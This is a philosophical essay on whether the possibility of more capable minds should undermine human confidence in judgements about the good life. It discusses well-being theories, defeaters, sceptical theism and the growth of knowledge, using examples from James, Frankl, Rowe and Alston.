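# Can humans judge what makes a life good if more capable minds may know better?

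## The question and the ideas needed to discuss it

People judge what makes a life good using human brains and concepts. A more capable mind, meaning one that surpasses humans in knowledge, reasoning or concepts, might judge differently. It could be a god, an alien, a distant descendant of ours or a machine. Should the possibility of such a mind make people less confident in their current judgements? This question is partly about value and partly about epistemology, the study of knowledge and of what justifies a belief.

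This report uses one example throughout. Joan is forty, is raising a daughter and has kept the same few friends since school. She judges that these things make her life a good one. On a walk, she stops to watch a dung beetle push its ball across the path. The beetle works hard, but Joan can see that its work doesn't amount to much. She wonders whether a mind as far above hers as hers is above the beetle's would think the same of her school runs and long phone calls. She has no evidence that such a mind exists and has found no flaw in her reasons for valuing her daughter, but she is less sure of her judgment than she was.

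### Three things Joan might be asking

She might be asking about the meaning of life, which is the purpose or significance, if any, of human existence as a whole. She might be asking about meaning in life, which is what makes one person's life significant or worthwhile, whether or not existence as a whole has a purpose. Or she might be asking whether she has a good life, meaning one that goes well for the person living it. Philosophers also call this well-being.

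According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007), most analytic philosophers who write about life's meaning now focus on meaning in a person's life, and comparatively few on the point of humanity as a whole. They broadly agree that meaning comes in degrees and that it differs from both happiness and moral rightness. Some cases also count against reducing meaning to well-being, as a minority of these philosophers would. Van Gogh's paintings became admired after his death, which seems to have added to the meaning of his life when his well-being could no longer change. And a person who gives up her own comfort to help the poor may gain meaning even if her well-being falls overall.

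Joan's worry doesn't apply equally to the three questions. If the universe has a purpose, a god or very advanced scientists might well know it when she doesn't, and her daily life gives her little evidence either way. She has more evidence about how her life goes for her, because she is living it. She could learn that humanity has no purpose and still consistently think that her friendships are good for her. It would take a further argument to show that a discouraging answer to the first question implies a discouraging answer to the third.

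### What makes a life go well

Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) sorted theories of the good life into three kinds, and this classification has become standard.

Hedonists hold that the best life is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. They use "pleasure" broadly, and Parfit's examples range from satisfying an intense thirst to reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy. He thought these experiences share no distinctive quality, and are all pleasures because people want them while having them. On this theory, Joan's daughter is good for Joan because of the experiences she brings. John Stuart Mill's well-known version of hedonism leaves room for others to correct Joan, even about her own experiences. Mill held that some pleasures are higher in quality than others, and that "competent judges" who have experienced both kinds should compare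 them. Joan has never had the pleasures of a more capable mind, if there are any, so by Mill's test she cannot rank her own against them.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. Parfit imagined a parent who tries to give his children a good start, then goes into exile and never hears of them again. The children fare badly, partly because of his mistakes. This does not affect his experience, so for a hedonist it is not bad for him. It is bad for him, though, on the version of the desire theory that counts only desires about one's own life, because he wanted to be a successful parent and was not. Joan too could be wrong about her life simply because she does not know how her daughter will turn out.

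A second difficulty for desire theorists is closer to Joan's worry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes an orphan who began training as a monk at the earliest age. He can stay, or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of the other two lives, and he gets what he wants. Yet his life might have gone better outside. Some desire theorists therefore appeal to what a person would want if she knew all the facts other than facts about value. This works for the monk, who could find out about gardening by trying it. It is less clear what it would mean for Joan to be fully informed about a life that no human could imagine.

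The remaining theories are objective lists, according to which certain things are good for people whether or not people want them. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, the development of one's abilities, the awareness of true beauty, and "having children and being a good parent", so Joan does well by it. Aristotle required that the good life lack nothing, so a list that omits even one good fails his test. This theory has the most obvious room for an unknown good, something valuable in itself that humans have not yet recognised. Philosophers compile their lists by reflective judgement, the faculty Joan has begun to doubt. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, hedonists and desire theorists have nothing else to rely on either.

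### Whether value depends on what anyone cares about

Suppose someone deceives Joan and she never finds out. A desire theorist says this is bad for her because she does not want to be deceived. Parfit's objective list theorist says people want not to be deceived because deception is bad for them. The same disagreement arises about value in general, over whether things are valuable because people care about them or people care about them because they are valuable.

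*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) defines value realism as the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, meaning our desires, approval and disapproval, and judgements about what is worthwhile. Attitude-dependence is the view that what is good for a being depends on what it cares about or would care about. These two views do not correspond exactly to the theories of the good life. For example, a value realist could hold that a person's good consists in getting what she wants, and that this is true independently of all attitudes.

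Asking whether a thing depends on minds is also not enough, because the phrase is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses the example of cars, which depend on minds in the sense that people design and build them, but not in the sense that a parked car disappears when nobody is thinking about it. Joan's friendships plainly require minds. A realist can accept that and still deny that the goodness of friendship depends on anyone's stance towards it.

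Joan can be wrong even if attitude-dependence is true. Street describes a view on which a person has a reason to do something if she would judge so in reflective equilibrium, the state she would reach by reflecting until her judgements fit together. Joan may be nowhere near that state, and a more capable mind might see where she would end up before she does. It could tell her that she has misjudged what she cares about. But it could not discover that her friendships are worthless for reasons unconnected with anything she cares about or would come to care about, whereas it might if realism is true.

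Street turns this difference into an objection to realism. Creatures disposed to look after their offspring left more descendants than those disposed to attack them, so Joan's conviction about her daughter is what we would expect natural selection to produce. If truths about value are independent of our attitudes and did not influence selection, the conviction could be correct only by coincidence. A realist may answer that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths, but Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation compared with the simpler one, that such judgements helped our ancestors to reproduce. She concludes that we should reject realism but can keep the judgements.

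Realists still defend the view that there are truths about value independent of minds. Timothy Williamson does so in *Good as Usual* (2025), and thinks we know many of these truths. Clarke-Doane (2026) replies in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that even if this is right, knowing as a matter of fact what one ought to do does not settle what to do. If Clarke-Doane is correct, a mind that knew every truth about value could tell Joan all of them, and she would still have to decide what to do.

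### What a more capable mind might have that Joan lacks

A more capable mind might simply have more facts than Joan, such as what her daughter will be like at thirty or what her friends say when she has left the room. Joan would understand these facts if someone told her.

A more capable mind might have more speed and memory. Every known agent has limits of this kind, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* notes, and no human can check all her beliefs against one another. Someone with a hundred thousand beliefs has about five billion pairs to compare, which would take nearly 160 years at one pair a second. A faster mind might find that two of Joan's firmest values conflict. Once it pointed them out, she could see the conflict for herself.

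Sounder judgement is harder for Joan to check. If she had to choose between a well-paid job far away and staying near her friends, she might give too much weight to the money. A wiser adviser with the same information and concepts might give each consideration its proper weight. She could listen to the adviser's reasons, but she would have to assess them with the judgement that is in question.

Some humans already have these advantages over others, but the last advantage is having concepts that no human has. Conceptual limitation is lacking the ideas needed to state a truth, as opposed to lacking evidence for it. If Joan is missing a truth in this way, she cannot wonder whether it is true, because she cannot formulate it. She can only wonder whether there are truths she cannot state.

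Some missing concepts are ones that nobody has learned yet. Nobody in 1500 had the concept of a gene, but schoolchildren now learn it in a few lessons. Other concepts might be unlearnable. The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property when its ways of forming concepts can never allow it to grasp that property. Whether an idea is out of reach may depend on what counts as the mind. A paper that Boudry (2023) co-wrote distinguishes the limits of bare brains from the limits of brains helped by tools and other people, and an idea that a bare brain cannot grasp may be within reach with that help. Joan or her descendants may some day check whether the concept she lacks matters to lives like hers, but only if humans can learn it.

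### Two ways to lose a belief

Joan has no argument that her life is bad. The epistemologist John Pollock distinguished two kinds of reason for giving up a belief, and his distinction helps show what she has instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* illustrates it with a field and a factory.

Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field and believes that there is a sheep there. The owner tells her that there are no sheep in the field. Now she has a reason to think her belief false, which Pollock called a rebutting defeater. In a factory, a visitor sees widgets that look red and believes that they are red. The superintendent explains that red lights are shining on them to show up hairline cracks. The widgets may well be red, but they would look red in that light whatever their colour, so their looking red no longer supports the belief. The visitor now has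 an undercutting reason, which is a reason to stop trusting the grounds for a belief but not a reason to think the belief false. In *Undercutting Defeat*, McGrath says that the ground remains in such cases but no longer justifies the belief, and adds that defeat also covers cases where a ground loses only some of its force.

Joan would be in Mary's position if a mind she had good reason to trust told her that friendship was worthless, but nobody has told her that. At most, the beetle gives her an undercutting reason: her sense that her daughter makes her life good may come from a mind poorly equipped to tell. Even if that reason is good, it doesn't support the thought that her life is pointless. It would leave her with a less confident verdict or none at all, and it would be a mistake in reasoning to despair because of that.

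The superintendent told the visitor that the lights were on, whereas Joan knows only that they might be.

### The argument for doubt

Her worry can now take the form of an argument.

1. Minds far more capable than human minds are possible.
2. Such minds could know of values that humans cannot conceive.
3. Those values could change the verdict on human lives, including the verdict that a life like Joan's is good.
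4. So humans should not trust their present verdicts on their lives.

The fourth line, the conclusion, does not follow from the other three by logic alone. Those three are claims about what could be true, and nearly everything anyone believes could turn out to be wrong. To reach the conclusion, a defender needs to show either that the possibility is serious or that even a remote possibility matters when we cannot estimate how likely it is. "Change the verdict" is also ambiguous. Taking an unknown good into account might show that Joan's life is not good at all, or only that some other life would be better, as the gardener's life might have been for the monk.

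Someone can accept something like premises 2 and 3 without having to accept the conclusion. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom imagines artists who stay healthy far beyond the usual lifespan and reach a maturity we can barely picture. He infers a serious possibility of "something very precious outside the human sphere". He treats this as a reason to develop the means to find out, but does not ask anyone to stop trusting the values they have.

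Premise 1 is only about what is possible, and few philosophers dispute it. Some people think humans could learn any idea with enough help, so they dispute premise 2, at least when "cannot conceive" means "can never conceive". Others dispute premise 3 because they think the human good depends on human nature and human concerns, and a value unconnected to either would have no bearing on how well Joan's life goes. Another objection to premise 3 is that a higher purpose could not settle whether our lives have meaning, since we can always ask whether the purpose is worth serving.

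Other critics do not dispute the three premises but deny that the conclusion follows from them. Philosophers of religion have debated a similar step in discussing sceptical theism, the view that human limits prevent us from inferring that God has no good reason to permit an evil.

Some people who accept the conclusion also recommend deference, which means adopting another's judgement in the belief that it is more likely to be right. They would leave the question of how to live to a more capable mind. But someone could accept the entire argument and still doubt that Joan could recognise such a mind's advice as wise, or use it if she did.

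## The argument from simpler minds: dogs, apes and children

Joan's doubt began with a comparison to a beetle. Writers have made similar comparisons for about 2,500 years, usually with an animal or a child instead of a beetle. These comparisons are meant to support premise 2 of the argument for doubt, that more capable minds could know of values humans cannot conceive.

1. A dog cannot grasp many human purposes, even when it plays a part in them.
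2. So when a dog finds no purpose in what people do to it, this shows almost nothing about whether there is one.
3. Humans may stand to some more capable mind as dogs stand to humans.
4. So when humans find no purpose in something, this may show almost nothing about whether there is one.

The second step rests on a point about evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, an observation counts against a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is false than when it is true. A dog at the vet's is equally likely to see no point in an injection whether the injection protects it or does nothing, so its bafflement makes it neither more nor less likely that the injection is useful. If you thought beforehand that the injection had a nine in ten chance of being useful, you should still think so after watching the dog.

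The argument is about people who look for a purpose and fail to find one. Joan's situation is slightly different, because she looks at her life and finds something good in it. The argument gives her reason to doubt that judgment only if we add the claim that something she can't see might count against the good she can see. Most writers who made these comparisons were not trying to show that.

### Apes, gods and cicadas

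The Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who lived around 500 BC, compared humans with gods in several short fragments. Johnstone (2020), in *On the Ethical Dimension of Heraclitus' Thought*, quotes one that says the wisest human "will appear as an ape in comparison with a god", and another that says a god finds a man foolish, as a man finds a child. Scholars disagree about whether the ape fragment, which comes from a Plato dialogue, is genuine. Heraclitus says in another fragment that to God all things are "fair and good and right", while people hold some things wrong and some right. This is more troubling for Joan, because such a god would not sort things into good and bad as she does, which is a deeper difference than having a better list of good things.

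On Johnstone's reading, Heraclitus thought most people live badly because they don't understand the world around them, and he wanted to wake them up rather than have them give up judging. On this reading, God's wisdom is the model for human wisdom, not a separate kind, so a person can come closer to it. If that is right, the child is a better comparison than the ape, because a child can grow up to understand what adults do.

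The *Zhuangzi* is a Chinese text whose oldest parts probably date from the Warring States period, which ended in 221 BC. In it, an enormous bird climbs ninety thousand *li*, many thousands of miles, before flying south. In Rose Novick's translation, a cicada and a dove smile at the bird. They fly up into an elm, sometimes fall to the ground before reaching it, and can't see why anyone would go further. The passage continues, "Small knowing does not reach big knowing". The translation in Facts and Details' *Zhuangzi on the Peng Bird and the Butterfly Dream* then describes a mushroom that lives for a morning and knows nothing of night and day.

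The cicada is wrong about the bird. It thinks the journey south is pointless because it has no use for such a journey itself. But it may be quite right about elms. The early commentator Guo Xiang read the story in roughly this way. In the translation given in *Birds and Beasts in the Zhuangzi*, he says that the extremes of small and great show "what is appropriate to one's natural capacity". On this reading, Joan would be foolish to sneer at a life she can't imagine, but she would have no reason to think less of her own. However, Guo's reading plays down the line about small and big knowing, which seems to rank the two.

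### James's dog and Frankl's ape

The American philosopher and psychologist William James gave an address called "Is Life Worth Living?" to a Christian students' association at Harvard. He was thinking of people whom too much reflection had brought close to suicide. He later included the address in *The Will to Believe, and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy* (1897).

James describes a terrier of his that bites a boy, whose father then demands damages. The terrier can watch the whole negotiation and see the money change hands without suspecting that any of this has to do with what it did. James also recalls, from his days as a medical student, a dog strapped to a board in a laboratory while experimenters cut into it. The dog can't see anything good in what is happening, but the experimenters hope to relieve the future suffering of animals and people. James thought that if the dog could glimpse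 this purpose, all that was heroic in it would accept its part. He suggested that a wider world may surround ours, as invisible to us as ours is to the dog.

James knew this was only a "maybe", but he answered that people act on maybes all the time. A climber who can escape only by a dangerous leap is more likely to make it if he trusts that he can. James thought the worth of life also depends partly on belief: "Believe that life *is* worth living, and your belief will help create the fact." He used the dog to argue that people are free to trust, at their own risk, in something they can't see.

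The climber's confidence helps because it steadies his legs. Joan's confidence might similarly help by making her a more patient mother and a more loyal friend. It is harder to see how her confidence could create a hidden purpose, although James speculated that God might draw strength from human faithfulness.

In *Man's Search for Meaning* (1946), Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist who had survived Nazi concentration camps, makes this argument using an ape. He describes a therapy group at his hospital that included a woman whose younger son had died at eleven. Her older son was disabled by polio, and she had tried to kill herself together with him. Frankl asked her to imagine looking back on her life from her deathbed. She said she had made a fuller life possible for her older son and that her life had not been a failure.

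Frankl then asked the group about an ape that researchers punctured again and again to develop a polio serum. Everyone agreed that it could never grasp the meaning of its suffering. He asked whether there might also be a world beyond the human one, in which human suffering has a meaning that people can't grasp. He called this ultimate meaning "super-meaning". He thought people have to bear being unable to understand life's meaning by reason, rather than endure a meaningless life, as some existentialists taught.

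Frankl asked the group only whether such a world was conceivable. In his own voice, he says that the ultimate meaning "necessarily exceeds" human intellect, which assumes that there is one. The ape analogy doesn't support that assumption. The mother had also already reached a verdict on her life, using ordinary human judgement, before Frankl brought up the ape, and he did not suggest that she take it back.

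These two cases also give limited support to Premise 2, which requires that the value itself be hidden, not just how the suffering serves it. The dog suffers so that others will suffer less, and the ape suffers so that children won't get polio. Dogs and apes have a stake in relief from suffering too, but they can't understand how being cut or punctured leads to it. Their position is similar to that of a chess novice described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, who knows that a grandmaster wants to win but can't see how a particular move helps.

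James gives a better example in a later essay, *On a Certain Blindness in Human Beings* (1899). A fox terrier that wants a walk watches its owner read a novel, and sees only a person sitting like a statue and staring at an object for hours. The pleasure of following a story is not a means to something the dog already wants. If a dog can miss a good of that kind, it is reasonable to think that humans could miss one too.

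### Wykstra's infant

In 1979, the philosopher William Rowe described a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire and takes five days to die. Nobody can think of a good that would require God to allow this. Rowe inferred that there probably isn't one, and that God therefore probably doesn't exist. Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that a one-month-old baby can't work out why its parents let it suffer certain pains, and that we should expect to be in the same position with God. He argued that, "given what we know of our cognitive limits", we would often be unable to see the goods that justify God in allowing suffering (quoted in Kallenberg, *Some Things Are Worth Dying For*, 2006).

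The example of the baby, unlike those of the dog and the ape, gives us reason to expect hidden purposes if God exists, rather than merely to accept that they are possible. Good parents plan for their children, and more intelligent parents plan further ahead. Rutledge argues in *The parent analogy* that the better, more able and more intelligent a caretaker is, the more likely it is to arrange future goods that those in its care don't notice.

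Wykstra was defending belief in God against one objection, not arguing that people can't tell good from bad. According to Kallenberg, he later retreated to the claim that the justifying goods are as likely as not to be beyond us. His argument also assumes that someone makes plans for us. An alien that has never heard of Earth might know of many goods that Joan can't conceive of, but it would have no purposes for her.

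### Dogs and babies cannot ask

Rowe answered Wykstra in 1996, in a passage that Kallenberg also quotes. He pointed out that a one-month-old can't consider the idea that its parents might have good reasons for letting it feel pain, whereas adults can. Adults can also distinguish what is good in itself from what is good as a means, rank some goods above others, and form an idea of goods that nobody on Earth has experienced, such as complete happiness in the presence of God.

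Children begin to raise the problem of evil early, even though they cannot solve it. When Frankl's daughter was about six, she asked him why people speak of the good Lord. He reminded her that the good Lord had cured her measles. She replied that he had sent her the measles in the first place.

This difference between humans and dogs makes step 3 less secure. Joan can suspect that her judgement is limited, look for evidence that it is, and ask someone who knows more. But she might ask whether there is a hidden good and still not recognise it. Kallenberg doubts that all adults have the concepts Rowe credits them with. He thinks some goods may be clear only to people with the right training, as the safety of a bridge is clear to an engineer. A more capable mind might also have an ability that humans lack entirely, as dogs lack the ability to ask questions. Rowe's reply suggests that the gap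 between us and such a mind is smaller than the comparison with dogs implies, but we don't know how large it is.

### The dog is right about the pain

If James's dog could judge that its pain is bad and that it serves no purpose, it would be wrong only about the purpose. The experimenters' purpose gives them a reason to cause the pain, but it doesn't make the pain good. If the pain were not bad, they would not need a reason. James himself says that the dog is in "a sort of hell", and he never suggests that the dog is wrong about that.

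A simpler mind can be right about whether something is good or bad in itself while being wrong about what else depends on it. Sceptical theists can accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their position allows people to judge reasonably that a thing is good or bad in itself, even if it prevents them from judging its overall value once all its consequences are counted.

This helps with part of Joan's worry, because she can go on thinking that an evening with her friends is good in itself, whatever a more capable mind knows. But she also thinks that her life as a whole is good, and she could more easily be wrong about that. A dog that drinks antifreeze because it tastes sweet is right about the taste but doesn't know that it is poisonous. Pain may also be an especially easy case, because a creature needs very few concepts to know that pain is bad. Judging the value of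 a friendship may not be as easy.

### Would a loving parent explain?

Critics have used Wykstra's comparison to argue against him. An article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies imagines a four-year-old who must have a leg amputated for medical reasons. Loving parents would explain this as well as they could in words the child knew, and would stay to comfort the child. Rowe (2006) adds in *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil* that no loving parents would use their child's hospital stay as a chance to go on holiday. Yet many people, including victims of the Holocaust, have suffered terribly with no sense that God was with them. If God is like a loving parent, Rowe argues, this silence is evidence that there is no God.

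Sceptical theists reply that God's silence might serve a hidden good too. Rowe admits that he can't rule this out and that the reversed analogy therefore doesn't refute them. I think it still has some force, because each further thing they must explain by a hidden good makes God less like a parent and so weakens the original comparison.

For Joan, the reversed analogy matters only if the more capable mind cares about her and can reach her. We could expect such a mind to tell her if it knew she was wasting her life, and none has. But this is no evidence about minds that are indifferent to her, which might tell her nothing, just as the researchers in Frankl's example did not explain themselves to the ape.

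### A possible purpose and an actual one

James could say what the laboratory dog was missing because, as he put it, "we live in both worlds". He knew the human purpose first and then noticed that the dog couldn't see it. Nobody has a similar outside view of human life. A dog can also fail to see the point of something that has none, such as a beating from a cruel owner.

Rowe makes a related point about God. God's mind may grasp goods that ours can't, but it doesn't follow that God permits suffering for their sake. If they were goods for the people who suffered, we would have reason to expect those people to know about them once the goods came about. Rowe's point also applies to Joan's friendships. There may be many values she can't conceive of, but possibly none of them affect how she should spend her evenings.

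The comparison with the dog and the ape gives her a reason to be less certain of her verdict, but not more pessimistic, because it doesn't show whether a hidden value would raise or lower that verdict. Her life might be worth less than she thinks, or it might be part of something that makes it worth a good deal more, as James and Frankl hoped.

### Mill's judges

Someone might try to settle the matter by asking who can better compare the two lives. Mill held that a competent judge must know both, which rules Joan out. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he wrote that it is better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig, and that if the pig disagrees, it is because it knows only its own side of the question. It is harder to say whether a more capable mind could rank its pleasures above Joan's.

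Mill required his judges to be capable of enjoying both kinds of pleasure, so knowing a lot about Joan would not be enough. A distant descendant who had once lived an ordinary human life might qualify, if it could still enjoy what it used to. Mill thought that people who give up higher pleasures for lower ones have often lost the capacity for the higher. The reverse could also happen, and a mind that had outgrown long phone calls might be no better a judge of them than someone who had never had a friend. An alien that had never cared for offspring or companions would fail Mill's test for the same reason Joan does. Whether a god would pass depends on whether it knows what human pleasures feel like.

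Mill's example is open to this objection, since no human has ever been a pig. He could answer that humans also eat, sleep and lie in the sun, and so know the pig's pleasures well enough. A more capable mind might share some of Joan's pleasures too, but we can't assume it would share the ones she cares about most.

Even a qualified judge would tell Joan only which pleasures are better. If it preferred its own pleasures to hers, she would learn that a better life than hers is possible, but not that hers is bad.

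### Blindness in both directions

In *On a Certain Blindness in Human Beings*, James gives a reason to doubt that a higher mind would see everything a lower one sees. A terrier can't understand its owner's novel, but the owner is just as unable to feel the dog's delight in "bones under hedges" and the smells of trees and lamp-posts. This fits badly with James's earlier claim that we live in both the dog's world and our own. We can see the dog's world in the sense that we know where the bones are, but we don't know what finding one is like for the dog.

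James had made the same mistake about people. In the mountains of North Carolina, he looked at valleys that settlers had newly cleared and saw only charred stumps, ugly fences and a ruined forest. When he asked his driver what sort of people lived there, the man replied "All of us" and explained that they weren't happy unless they were bringing one of these valleys under cultivation. James realised that the stumps reminded the settlers of hard work and of safety for their families. He also quotes Robert Louis Stevenson's memory of boys who met on cold nights with smelly tin lanterns hidden under their coats. An observer would have seen some wet children talking nonsense, but the boys were blissfully happy because each knew that he had a lantern.

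A more capable mind might see Joan's school runs the way James first saw the clearings. James concluded that nobody should be quick to call another form of life meaningless, because no single observer can see everything that is true or good. If he is right, greater intelligence alone does not qualify a mind to dismiss Joan's life.

His essay only partly supports her, however. James says that when two observers disagree, the truer side is "the side that feels the more", and a more capable mind might feel more than Joan does, even about her own daughter. He also holds that a life is genuinely significant if the person living it feels eager about it. A value realist can deny this, since people can be eager about things that aren't worth it. And James corrected his mistake by asking one question of someone who spoke his language. A mind with concepts that Joan lacks could perhaps ask her what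 her friends mean to her, understand her answer, and still disagree with her.

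## The argument from the history of knowledge

The second main argument for doubt starts from the fact that we know many truths that earlier people had no way to state. It relies on this record because nobody can look back at humanity from the position of a more capable mind.

1. People in the past lacked the concepts needed to state many truths that we now know.
2. Nothing suggests that the discovery of new concepts has come to an end.
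3. So there are probably truths that people today lack the concepts to state.
4. Truths about value are probably no exception.
5. So there are probably values for which people today have no concepts.

The history of knowledge supports premise 2 of the argument for doubt, that more capable minds could know of values humans cannot conceive, as long as "cannot conceive" means "cannot yet conceive". It is not direct evidence of ideas that humans could never learn, because somebody learned every idea in the historical record.

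### From physics to values

In *The Inductive Argument from Evil* (1991), William Alston used the growth of knowledge to answer Rowe's argument about the burned fawn. Nobody could think about gravitation, electromagnetic fields or curved space-time until scientists had developed the concepts. Older distinctions, such as the one between knowledge and opinion, also had to be developed before anyone could use them. Alston called it "an irresistible induction" that this process has further to go, and he asked why values should be an exception.

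He gave no examples of values that people had discovered. He thought someone could write a history of how humans came to recognise them, but that it would be harder than writing the history of science. Step 4 therefore rests on a comparison with physics. People long lived among electrons without noticing them, because nobody can detect an electron without instruments. But friendship is part of ordinary experience, and it is hard to imagine whole societies having friends and failing to notice that this was good. The comparison works better for goods that nobody has had the chance to experience, since we may have no more access to those than people in 1500 had to electrons.

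Daniel Howard-Snyder, another philosopher of religion, makes a similar case that he calls the Progress Argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, humans have made significant progress in knowing moral truths, including which things are good in themselves, and there is no good reason to think this progress has stopped. So there are goods we do not yet know about, and God might permit evil for their sake. Howard-Snyder himself concludes only that it would not be surprising if more goods remained to be discovered, and he admits we have little evidence about when our ancestors discovered particular ones.

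Howard-Snyder was replying to Michael Tooley, who had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same history. Tooley argued that humans have found very few things that are good in themselves, and none in about the last three thousand years, which makes it extremely unlikely that there are any more. Howard-Snyder answered that this shows at most that humans have found all the goods they are now able to find, just as cats have found all the goods that cats can. He added that the ability to conceive of goods depends on the brain, which may have developed irregularly over tens of thousands of years, in which case long gaps between discoveries would be normal.

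A rough calculation supports him about the gaps. If humans discovered ten basic goods at random times over 50,000 years, or one every 5,000 years on average, any given stretch of 2,500 years would have about a 60% chance of containing no discovery. But his reply also weakens the argument from progress. If nobody knows when people discovered the goods we have, then nobody knows that they discovered them one after another, and the argument depends on knowing that.

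### Alston's six limits

Alston ended his paper with a list of the human limits he had relied on.

1. We lack data, for example about the distant future and the secrets of other people's hearts.
2. Some things are too complex for us to handle.
3. It is hard to tell what is really possible, such as whether there could be free and intelligent creatures that cannot feel pain.
4. We do not know the full range of possibilities.
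5. We do not know the full range of values.
6. We are limited in our ability to make considered value judgements, above all when we compare large and complex wholes.

Only the fifth limit is about unknown goods. It is close to Michael Bergmann's claim, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, that we have no good reason to think the goods we know of are representative of all the goods there are.

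Few philosophers doubt that we have these limits, but it is less clear which judgements those limits undermine. Alston denied that he was a sceptic about knowledge in general. He thought we can't know that God has no good reason to permit a certain evil, just as we can't know that there is no life elsewhere in the universe. In both cases, we would have to rule out the existence of something in a territory we have barely explored.

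If Joan believes that no kind of life could be better than hers, she is making a claim of that sort and should give it up. Her belief that her friends are good for her is different, because it concerns something she has known well for decades. Her verdict on her life as a whole is harder to classify. Alston doubted that he could say which of two cultures was better overall, even after a lifetime of studying both. Joan can call her life good without ranking it against any other, but she must still weigh many things together, and the sixth limit applies to that.

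### How young is human inquiry?

J. L. Schellenberg, in *The Evolutionary Answer to the Problem of Faith and Reason*, argues from how much time may lie ahead. Humans have been capable of some form of religion for about 50,000 years, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, which is 20,000 times as long. He asks readers to imagine a book in which each letter stands for a century. The history of religion so far would take up a few lines on the first page, and the time that may remain would fill the rest of the book and at least nine more of the same length.

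Schellenberg adds that humans are still emotionally primitive and prone to violence, so we may be poorly prepared for deep insight. He accepts that intelligent life could soon die out, and claims only that we are not entitled to rule out a very long future. He concludes that the failings of existing religions are not yet a good reason to give up on religion. In *What If Human Work on Religion Is Just Getting Started?* (2019), he calls the whole human effort to understand transcendent things "hugely underdeveloped". Schellenberg (2013) also thinks that confident atheism is as premature as religious belief.

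But a long future doesn't guarantee discoveries. People could play noughts and crosses for another billion years without finding a new opening move, because there are only nine squares. Schellenberg's figures show how much time there may be to search for unknown goods, but not whether any exist.

According to Ward's (2013) review of *Evolutionary Religion*, Schellenberg's argument applies to present beliefs that are precise, detailed, profound, attractive, ambitious and controversial. A doctrine about the purpose of the universe could easily have all these features. Joan's belief that her friends are good for her is attractive and perhaps profound, but it is not detailed, and hardly anyone disputes it. The argument therefore gives her more reason to doubt views about the meaning of life than judgments about whether her life is good.

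Parfit took a similar view of ethics. He titled the last pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) "How both human history, and the history of ethics, may be just beginning". He thought that belief in God had prevented people from reasoning freely about morality, and that open disbelief by a majority was very recent. He described ethics without religion as "the youngest and the least advanced" of the sciences (quoted in the London Review of Books). Since nobody can know how it will develop, he thought it reasonable to have high hopes.

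Rosen (2013), in *Non-Religious Ethics?*, doubts that ethics made a fresh start when religion declined. Christian thinkers mostly held that people can recognise what is good through their own reason, which is why Catholic ethics could take so much from Aristotle. The decline of religion also didn't lead to agreement, since secular people still disagree about justice and equality. If Rosen is right, ethics is at least 2,500 years old, and we can't explain a lack of new goods in that time by saying the subject is new.

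### Alternatives that nobody thought of

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out all the others they can think of. This leads them astray if they haven't thought of the true theory, just as a detective who clears every suspect but one will accuse the wrong person if the culprit was never a suspect.

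Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fit the evidence of their time as well as the ones they held, and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for example, thought children resemble their parents because parts of the parent's body shed tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs. He did not consider that parent and child might be alike because both developed from the same line of hereditary material. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives and applies it mainly to theories about things far from everyday experience.

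Natural selection was itself once an unconceived alternative. In 1802, William Paley argued that an eye is too well made to have come about by chance, so it must have had a designer. He had not thought of a third explanation, which Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace made public in 1858. Every farmer already knew that animals vary and pass on their features, but people had lacked a way to put these facts together. Thomas Huxley thought it was extremely stupid not to have come up with the idea.

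The electron is a better example of conceptual limitation than natural selection, because understanding it required a newer idea. A chemist in 1800 thought of atoms, if at all, as the smallest pieces of matter, and could not have asked how much charge an electron carries. Physicists came to accept a particle smaller than an atom after J. J. Thomson's experiments in 1897. However, neither the electron nor natural selection was a discovery of something that makes a life good.

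Stanford's problem also applies to judgments about value when people reach them by elimination. A philosopher might adopt an objective list theory because hedonism gives the wrong answer about Parfit's exiled father and the desire theory gives the wrong answer about the monk. But there could be a fourth kind of theory that nobody has thought of. Joan reasons the same way if she concludes that her life is the best one open to her after comparing it with the few others she has imagined.

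But she didn't come to value her friends by ruling out alternatives. A better theory might show that every philosopher so far has been wrong about why friendship is good, and friendship could still be good. Similarly, Darwin was wrong about how heredity works but right that children resemble their parents.

### Slavery and sexual harassment

Alston did not give a history of values, so we need to look at actual changes in moral opinion. In each case, people might have found a new good, extended an old one to more people, or given a name to a wrong.

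When the British parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of its empire, people had long seen freedom as a good. Roman citizens prized it and sometimes granted it to slaves as a reward, and slaves ran away or rebelled to get it. As Rosen notes, people in the ancient world generally thought slavery justifiable, "however regrettable". They could hardly have found it regrettable without some idea of what slaves lost. The abolitionists extended to slaves a good that slave owners already valued for themselves.

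The second case, which Miranda Fricker describes in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), comes closer to a missing concept. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because a professor kept groping her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she did not know how to describe what had happened and said her reasons were personal. The state turned her down. In 1975, a group of women with similar experiences met to help her and considered phrases such as "sexual intimidation" before settling on "sexual harassment".

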